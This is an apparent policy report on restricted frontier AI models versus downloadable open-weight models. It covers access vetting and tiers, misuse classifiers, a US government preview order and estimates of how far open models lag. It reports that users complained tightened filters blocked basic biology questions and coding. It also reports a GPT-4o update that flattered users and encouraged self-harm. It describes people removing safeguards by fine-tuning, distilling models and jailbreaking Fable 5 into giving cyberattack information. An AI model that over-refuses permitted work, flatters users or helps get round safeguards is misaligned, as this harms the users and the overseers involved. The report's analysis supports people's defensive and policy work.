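# Restricted frontier AI and freely downloadable models: can they coexist, and what would countries have to agree?

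## Metered and unmetered access to AI models

Companies that build large AI models offer them to the public in two ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on servers they control, and people use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta with its Llama models and many others have published models as files that anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI has also published weaker models this way. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and the leading ones are restricted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the downloadable models "only several months" behind.

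Developers have recently begun giving selected users access to their strongest models before the general public, and in June 2026 the US government ordered one company to block all access by foreigners. These tighter restrictions may achieve little if the people they exclude can download a comparable model a few months later.

### What weights are, and what publishing them changes

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. In training, the developer's computers adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Running the model means combining the weights with a user's text to compute a reply. The software for this is ordinary, but the weights are expensive to produce. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group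 of experts. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can use the model without spending that money, given enough computing power to run it.

When someone queries a hosted model, the weights stay in the operator's data centre. The query goes there, usually with an account name or access key. Software may screen the query before it reaches the model, which generates an answer piece by piece, and more software may check the answer before it goes back to the user. At any of these points, the operator can log the exchange, filter it, flag it for review or end the session. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people who set out to defeat such safeguards still succeed at a high rate.

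Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines instead of going through an operator. The developer does not see how they use or change it, and they can delete any filter that came with it. The refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove, because users can undo them by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of chosen examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

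A developer also cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected file and hoped that people would switch. Hosting sites can delete a model from their own pages, which stops many casual users, but copies elsewhere survive. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for open models at the frontier but acknowledges that it may be impossible to withdraw one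 whose dangers are discovered after release.

The lack of control is also why people want open weights. A researcher can examine the model's internals, a firm can keep confidential records on its own machines, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt the model to it. "Open-weight" is usually a more accurate term for these models than the common label "open source", since most developers publish the weights without the training code or the data, and some attach a licence that restricts use. A developer can sue anyone who breaches such a licence, but has no means of finding out who has done so.

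### The four powers of an operator

Access to a model is metered when the operator of the service can do four things. It can identify each user by requiring a login or, for riskier uses, proof of identity. It can limit which abilities are available, for which purposes, and how many queries a user can make each day. It can monitor use by keeping records and searching them for problems. And it can withdraw access from one person or everyone at any time. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described all of these among the controls open to a developer who serves a model from the cloud. By then, OpenAI was applying several of them to GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It required customers to get approval, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

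The four powers depend on one another. A daily quota does little if the operator cannot tell customers apart, because one customer can open ten accounts. An operator can cut someone off only after noticing what they did, and the ban works only if they cannot return under a new name. All four powers also require that nobody outside the operator's control has the model's weights. Metering ends if a thief copies the weights, just as it does if the developer publishes them. A user can also partly reproduce a model without stealing anything, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. Quotas are one defence against this technique, called distillation.

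Access can be metered whether or not users pay for it. A charity could run a model free of charge and keep all four powers, while a company that sold a downloadable file at a high price would keep none. Charging has the side effects of discouraging bulk use and helping to identify customers, since a credit card provides more information about them than an email address does.

Metering also differs from secrecy. If a developer lets nobody use its model, the model is secret and there is no access to meter. With metered access, outsiders can learn a great deal about a model without ever holding its weights. Shevlane suggests that researchers send the developer a tool for analysing the model's inner workings, and that the developer run it and send back the results. Metering requires the developer to keep the weights to itself, but it can still publish its test results, methods and mistakes.

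### Three awkward cases

A free chatbot that requires an account is metered, but only thinly, since the account often leads only to an email address. The operator can still cap messages, scan conversations and close accounts, though it may not do so in time. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) notes that an attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had worked on the plan with ChatGPT. Solaiman, who heads global policy at Hugging Face, distinguishes between a model that is available and one that is accessible. A chatbot with a text box is more accessible, and so far more useful to an unskilled attacker, than a file that takes programming to run. A service that handles millions of queries a day is also hard to monitor, and an operator can leave these powers unused. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a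 statement by eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, says that closed models without adequate monitoring or enforcement forfeit the safety advantage that keeping the weights private could bring.

The second case is an open-weight model that a customer rents from a cloud company. This is common because the largest open models need hardware that few people own. Solaiman's example is Llama 3 405B, which many would-be users cannot afford to run. The cloud company has all four powers over its customers, but it does not control the model, since a customer it turns away can get the same file and run it elsewhere. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Z.ai, a developer of open-weight models, as being in this position. Z.ai can guard its own hosted service, but its protections disappear for anyone who runs the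 weights independently. Metering therefore applies to a route of access, and one model can have several routes. For someone with a strong motive, only the least guarded route matters. The cost of hardware does keep many people on the guarded routes, including both honest researchers and criminals. This provides some protection, but it depends on what people can pay, and no operator decides whom it stops.

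A closed model that runs on the customer's own premises is the hardest kind to classify as metered or unmetered. The closest well-documented example is Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude that the US Department of War has used since March 2025 through partner companies' platforms. The weights are not public, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses the model. It also records as undisputed that Anthropic's usage rules, including bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, are purely contractual. A monitor inside the system scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court in April that it also had no "kill switch".

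By the definition above, Anthropic does not meter this model; the customer does any metering, over its own staff. Anthropic's training still has an effect, because refusals trained into the weights go wherever the weights go. Those refusals mattered in court. The department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and although the California judge ruled for the company in August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a parallel case the next month by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But the developer fixes trained refusals before delivery and has no access afterwards, so it cannot tighten, loosen or switch off anything in response to what the customer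 does.

Hardware may restore some of the control a developer loses when its model runs on a customer's machines. Google offers its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, and TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described the plan as covering sites with no outside network connection. To protect the weights there, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* points to confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted even while working on it and can prove to an outsider which software it is running. If this protection holds, the customer can use the model but can't copy or retrain it. An expiring key would also let the developer withdraw access, though only when the key ran out, an idea Shevlane had already raised for software licences. The developer still couldn't monitor how the model was used at an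 isolated site.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

The idea of rationing access to a language model dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI declined to publish the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface, and OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse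 but hardly any acting on it, though state agencies and skilled criminals would not have revealed themselves there.

Meanwhile, a student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish it, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By the end, OpenAI itself thought that holding back no longer worked, since motivated people could replicate the results. Staged release had delayed outsiders' access to the file, but OpenAI held none of the four powers over them once they had it.

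For that reason, Shevlane classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access, his 2022 term for controlled, arm's-length use of a model that stays with its developer. He thinks selective disclosure suits this technology badly. Microsoft researchers had tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Shevlane argues that releasing partial information cannot allow good uses while preventing bad ones. Structured access avoids this problem because the developer lets people use the model but keeps the file, and his main example was GPT-3.

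The obvious objection to metered access is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead. He also argues that publishing the weights spreads power less than it seems to, because it lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. The second point is a good one. The first was a hope in 2022 and mostly still is. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written at the British defence think tank RUSI in the summer of 2026, traces restrictions on access from GPT-2's staged release to the present and finds that companies still set terms ad hoc, with no shared standard.

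### What "coexist" can mean

Bateman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that open and closed models "will inevitably co-exist in a hybrid ecosystem". This has held up as a description of the market. But people who argue over whether the two can coexist are often arguing about different things, three of which need to be separated.

Suppose an operator meters access to a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and admits only vetted users. If an open-weight model can do the same some months later, the restriction can protect people only during those months. How much it helps depends on how long the gap is and what defenders manage to do in that time.

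Free alternatives may make it harder for closed developers to keep funding frontier models. These developers charge for access to recover the cost of training, and free models put pressure on their prices. According to the researcher Frank Nagle, quoted by MIT Sloan, most organisations do not need to pay six times as much for a small gain in performance. If enough customers agree, the money for the next frontier model will have to come from another source.

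Another question is whether states will tolerate the arrangement, both those that host frontier developers and those that depend on them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary used export control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all customers because it saw no clean way to comply otherwise. RUSI argues that this showed allies how quickly they could lose a frontier model, and that such episodes push other countries towards open weights and towards building their own models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

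Metered access could succeed commercially while providing very little protection. Closed developers might prosper for years on customers who pay for convenience and support, even as every dangerous ability they withhold appears in a free download within months. Metered access might also protect well for as long as it lasts but fail commercially, because the models worth withholding are the ones customers would pay most for. The June directive illustrates a third combination, in which shutting out every foreigner, about as strict as metering gets, gave governments that had been content to rent American models a reason to stop, according to RUSI.

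## How developers restrict their most capable models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the models named in the June directive, on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Any paying customer could use Fable 5, but a weaker model usually answered requests for help with hacking or laboratory biology. Mythos 5 answered the hacking requests itself, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations it had approved.

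The arrangement grew out of Project Glasswing. In April, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

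OpenAI runs a similar scheme. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now goes by the name Daybreak.

### Vetting

The text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, but a developer can learn who is asking by vetting users. A security team may ask for a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to check that the flaw is real, while a criminal may ask for the same code to break in. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives this overlap as a reason for strong safeguards, since a query that helps a professional could be dangerous coming from someone else.

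Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare, along with companies and nonprofits whose code many others rely on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements. This approach favours large institutions, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need tools this strong, which is too many for it to select individually.

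Anthropic therefore also takes applications, and its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence it accepts as of late 2026. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Firms that want to use the model for offensive testing, where a client pays them to break into its systems, must provide more evidence, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An established firm can point to a recognised accreditation or to recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller one must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference.

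Applicants must also attest that they protect their own accounts. They must replace the keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days, and for offensive work they must also run background checks on staff and use devices that the organisation controls. These rules matter because anyone who steals an approved customer's key also gets that customer's permissions. Anthropic aims to answer the simplest applications in two days and those for offensive testing in two weeks, though offensive testing applications currently take longer because demand is high.

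OpenAI's scheme started with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove they work in defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Its help page describes these factors in general terms, whereas Anthropic's lists acceptable documents. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to log in, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported. Those without one revert to standard access.

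### Tiers of permission

Users are approved for a particular tier of access. Both companies offer a lower tier for defensive work and a higher tier for offensive testing, and Anthropic has a third for systems whose failure could endanger the public.

| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default cap on users |
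| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Ordinary safeguards stay on for the newest models |
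| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses | Separate approval for the strongest cyber model |

Anthropic gives every tier the same models and varies the work that its filters allow, so a lone volunteer who maintains a widely used program can work with a Mythos model. OpenAI varies both the work allowed and the models, which ties the level of trust more closely to the strength of the model. Blue members, for example, get fewer refusals than the general public on GPT-6 Sol but the same treatment on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where only Red approval makes a difference. OpenAI also offers Red members specialised cyber models, though the strongest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further application.

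Every tier keeps some safeguards. Anthropic forbids at every tier extortion, mass destruction of data and interference in elections, and approval for security work doesn't remove its biology filters. A company's approval doesn't automatically cover all its staff, and on business accounts an administrator usually has to assign it to particular people or projects. At OpenAI, approved users get the ordinary version unless they switch on the reduced safeguards.

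Since August, Anthropic has also sold the results of Mythos without access to the model. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a malicious user can steer a model directly. Shevlane's proposal for researchers works on the same principle. Selling only the results lets Anthropic serve far more defenders than it could vet in depth. But a list of flaws is also useful to attackers, so the company still relies on customers to scan only their own code.

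### Filters and fallback

Fable 5 needs stronger filters than Mythos 5 because Anthropic does not vet Fable 5's users the way it vets Mythos 5's. The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When one flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model at the time of launch, responds instead. The user sees a notice of the switch.

Falling back to a weaker model is less frustrating than a refusal, because someone whose innocent question looks suspicious still gets a competent answer. But the public can then get whatever dangerous help the weaker model will give, so the design works only if that model is safe enough to answer questions the stronger one may not. Opus 4.8 therefore has its own safeguards.

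The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. The cybersecurity classifiers cover offensive tasks in general as well as writing exploits. The biology classifiers are broader still, because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, as earlier Claude models did, was enough. In one test, its models outperformed specialised protein models, without any training for the task, at predicting how genetic changes to a virus used in gene therapy would affect the assembly of its shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and planned a separate programme in which selected researchers would use the model with the biology classifiers off and the cybersecurity classifiers on.

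According to Anthropic, the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people who use the model to write reports or ordinary software, so a biologist or a security engineer would run into the filters much more often. Anthropic acknowledged making the filters stricter than ideal to release the model sooner, and it tightened them again in the version it restored on 1 July. Some users then complained that they could not get answers to basic biology questions and that coding had become more restricted, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic replied that it would try to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

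### Monitoring and withdrawal

A classifier can miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. To catch such attacks, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' clouds. It has promised not to train new models on the data, and it logs each time an employee looks at it.

The rule has affected where customers can use the models. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet let people review the flags that software raises, so most Bedrock customers can't join the verification programme. Some organisations are exempt from data retention and can use the programme for internal work with no records kept. Anthropic has given up much of its power to monitor them, presumably because it trusts them or because they could not otherwise become customers.

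Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A person who loses special access can still use the public models. If a company using the API exceeds its allotted number of users in the offensive tiers, all of its projects automatically lose their special access until it is back under the limit. Anthropic can also withdraw a model from everyone, as it did on the day of the June directive.

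### The government's preview

Until June 2026, developers largely set the terms of these schemes themselves. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the US government a role in them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs several agencies to create a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

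A participating developer can ask the government whether a forthcoming model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model, and the two choose those partners together. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model whose main danger was biological.

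Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and briefed companies on it a few days later. After the briefing, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Smaller developers objected. A lab that wasn't briefed cannot easily judge whether to take part in a scheme it hasn't read, and critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

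The previews may also not be fully voluntary. Anthropic promised federal authorities early access to its future models as part of the settlement that ended the June directive, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). OpenAI gave the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls that preview "government-mandated". Even without a mandate, OpenAI had good reason to offer a preview, because it had just seen a competitor's best product shut down.

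### Who decides, and who can object

RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for access tiers, including the need to vet experts before giving them a model without guardrails, but it objects to the lack of accountability. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone who is denied access can do about it. It contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, under which the AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under powers set out in a published law.

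Anthropic has partly addressed the complaint RUSI made in June about published criteria. By October, a security firm could read what it needed to show for the two lower tiers. The government's threshold remains secret. There is a plausible case for this secrecy, because a published test would show developers how to stay just below the threshold and tell foreign states which abilities worry the NSA. That case is stronger for the test questions than for the rest of the framework, such as how the government picks trusted partners or what it may do with a model during the 30 days. RUSI wonders whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was simply the number the parties could agree on.

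Developers have made less progress on appeals. A rejected applicant to Anthropic can reapply after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic also decides the new application. This matters commercially as well as for security, because a firm whose business is finding flaws is at a disadvantage if its rivals have a stronger model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of advantage in an industry that used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure.

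RUSI complains that the new arrangements exclude every country except the United States, including allies. This overstates the case for Glasswing, whose June expansion reached more than 15 countries and which Anthropic says it will extend further abroad. The complaint is more accurate where the US government takes part in the decision. When the Commerce Department began to relax the June restrictions, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. An allied country's grid operator that wants Anthropic's highest tier must pass a review conducted in collaboration with the US government.

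Developers mainly respond to all of this that they have little time. If comparable models will soon be available without safeguards, a company that waited for an international standard would miss the period in which restriction could help. RUSI concedes that standards bodies are slow, and suggests that developers and governments start by agreeing on minimum disclosures and a shared vocabulary. It also argues that a common standard would benefit the companies. Without one, each must negotiate with the government alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse.

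### Leaks, and the pause on general release

An approved customer can let someone else use its access. OpenAI bans members from reselling access or passing requests through for third parties, and Anthropic treats serving customers without permission as grounds for removal. But an identity check only establishes who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. Hardware passkeys, expiring keys and caps on users make it harder to lend or steal access, and monitoring may reveal a sudden change in how an account is used. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

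The filters can also fail. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on almost any request. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use them at scale.

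An attacker doesn't need a universal jailbreak, though. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to provide information about how to carry out a cyberattack, which led to the export directive. Anthropic argued that other models, including Opus 4.8, could have found the same flaw and written an exploit for it. If so, the bypass gave attackers little new, but it still showed that a capable team could get past filters that had just withstood extensive testing. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique and doesn't show how well the filters will block new ones.

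Anthropic's confidence in its filters has varied. On 2 June, it wrote in its Glasswing announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later, it launched Fable 5 and described its safeguards as "now robust enough". In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report. OpenAI had just adopted new safety practices after finding that its forthcoming Astra model might pose a critical cyber risk.

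By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in an essay that also announced a delay in training the company's next model. He wrote that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has delayed some launches and will last until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

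The pause is better evidence about the filters than the test results are, because Anthropic loses sales by pausing. It suggests that models can improve faster than filters do, so filters good enough for one generation may not be good enough for the next. It doesn't show that the filters on existing models have failed, since Anthropic still sells those models. Anthropic also set the standard itself, and can lift the pause whenever it judges that the filters meet that standard. In the meantime, it could still release a new model to vetted organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview in April, because it relies on knowing who those users are as well as on filtering what they ask.

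## How far open-weight models lag behind

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing partly by forecasting that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Applied to open-weight models, which anyone can download, this is a forecast of capability lag, meaning how long they take to reach a level of ability after a closed model does. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to about eight, and the estimates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, span that whole range. They differ mostly because researchers test different abilities, require a closer or looser match, and measure from different starting dates.

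### Points, months and thresholds

Suppose the best closed model scores 80 on a test, the best open-weight model scores 70, and closed models first scored 70 five months ago. The gap in score is 10 points and the lag is five months. A bank's security team that wants to know when criminals will be able to download a model that can break into its network needs the date on which an open-weight model reaches that level of ability, and neither number gives it. That level might correspond to a score of 65, which open-weight models have already passed, or 95, which no model has reached.

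Let F(t) be the best score of any closed model available on day t, and O(t) the best score of any open-weight model. The gap in score is F(t) − O(t). The lag is t − s, where s is the first day a closed model scored at least O(t). For a danger threshold C, the relevant date is the first day O(t) reaches C.

Defined this way, the lag is the age of the best open-weight model's abilities. Nobody can measure how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model until one of them does. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so figures for release day are lower than an average over time would be. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

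The lag can stay constant while the gap in ability widens. Ability is often measured by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If this length doubles every D months for closed models and open-weight models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies this to data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. It gives a lag of about 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3.

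Hacking may already have gone through a change like this. Lyptus Research estimates, as reported by The Decoder, that the length of offensive cyber tasks AI can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. At the recent pace, that lag means closed models can handle tasks twice as long as open models can, but at the slower pace it would mean only 1.5 times as long.

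If closed models can first do a dangerous task in March and open-weight models lag by five months, open-weight models will be able to do it around August, however far closed models have advanced by then. Faster progress can therefore widen a company's lead in capability over open-weight models without making each of its restrictions protect people for any longer.

### Epoch AI's measurement

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests). For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap in score,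 calculated separately, was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model beat an earlier closed model in at least 5% of recalculations, Epoch treated it as having caught up. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The margins of error are several points wide, so Kimi could well count as level with Gemini under Epoch's rule. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

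The 8-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The score gap does not allow for near misses, which probably explains part of the mismatch with the four-month estimate.

Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is weak evidence that the lag is growing, since a different matching rule changes the result by two months. Epoch thinks both figures in the newer estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Epoch also leaves out models with too few public results, and developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

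Closed models seem to have improved faster since then. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 in April. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* a score of 166 for Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, and higher scores for two other closed models. If Epoch has kept the scale comparable, the closed frontier gained about 7 points in just over four months, compared with about 9 in the previous eight and a half months. A four-month lag would then mean a larger gap in ability than it did in the spring.

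A gap measured on a single day can also mislead. Mozilla recorded a gap of only five index points on 1 September and noted that it resets with each release cycle. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 that same day, according to Raschka's dates.

Raschka uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and measures how many days before an open-weight model's release a public closed model first matched or beat its score. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. In 2026 it was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. These selected releases show no clear trend.

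On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5 less than five months after Fable 5's launch and about seven months after Anthropic's April forecast, near the early end of what Anthropic predicted. But a general index is a poor guide to hacking ability, which was Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos.

### Cyber abilities

Epoch finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cyber version of the index. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this estimate to 16 October 2026. It also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

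The British and American governments' testing bodies had reported somewhat shorter cyber lags in July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. By its tests, the lag has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

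The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber abilities. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a longer overall lag of about six months, the reverse of Epoch's pattern. Timing may explain part of the difference in the cyber figures. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had observed. An open-weight model could be four months behind in June by matching a model from before those jumps, but its successors would need a much larger improvement to keep the same lag. UK AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether they would achieve it.

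Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise attempts that would set off alarms.

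A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten is good enough to cross a threshold if the attacker can tolerate the failures. A criminal who tries a hundred weakly protected companies doesn't need the reliability that a firm wants from its own software. When a model crosses the threshold therefore depends on how often it must succeed, and for attackers this may happen well before the date estimated from average scores.

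### Why the estimates disagree

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind closed models depends heavily on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with closed models released two months earlier. UK AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks, and CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind overall, at about the level of GPT-5.

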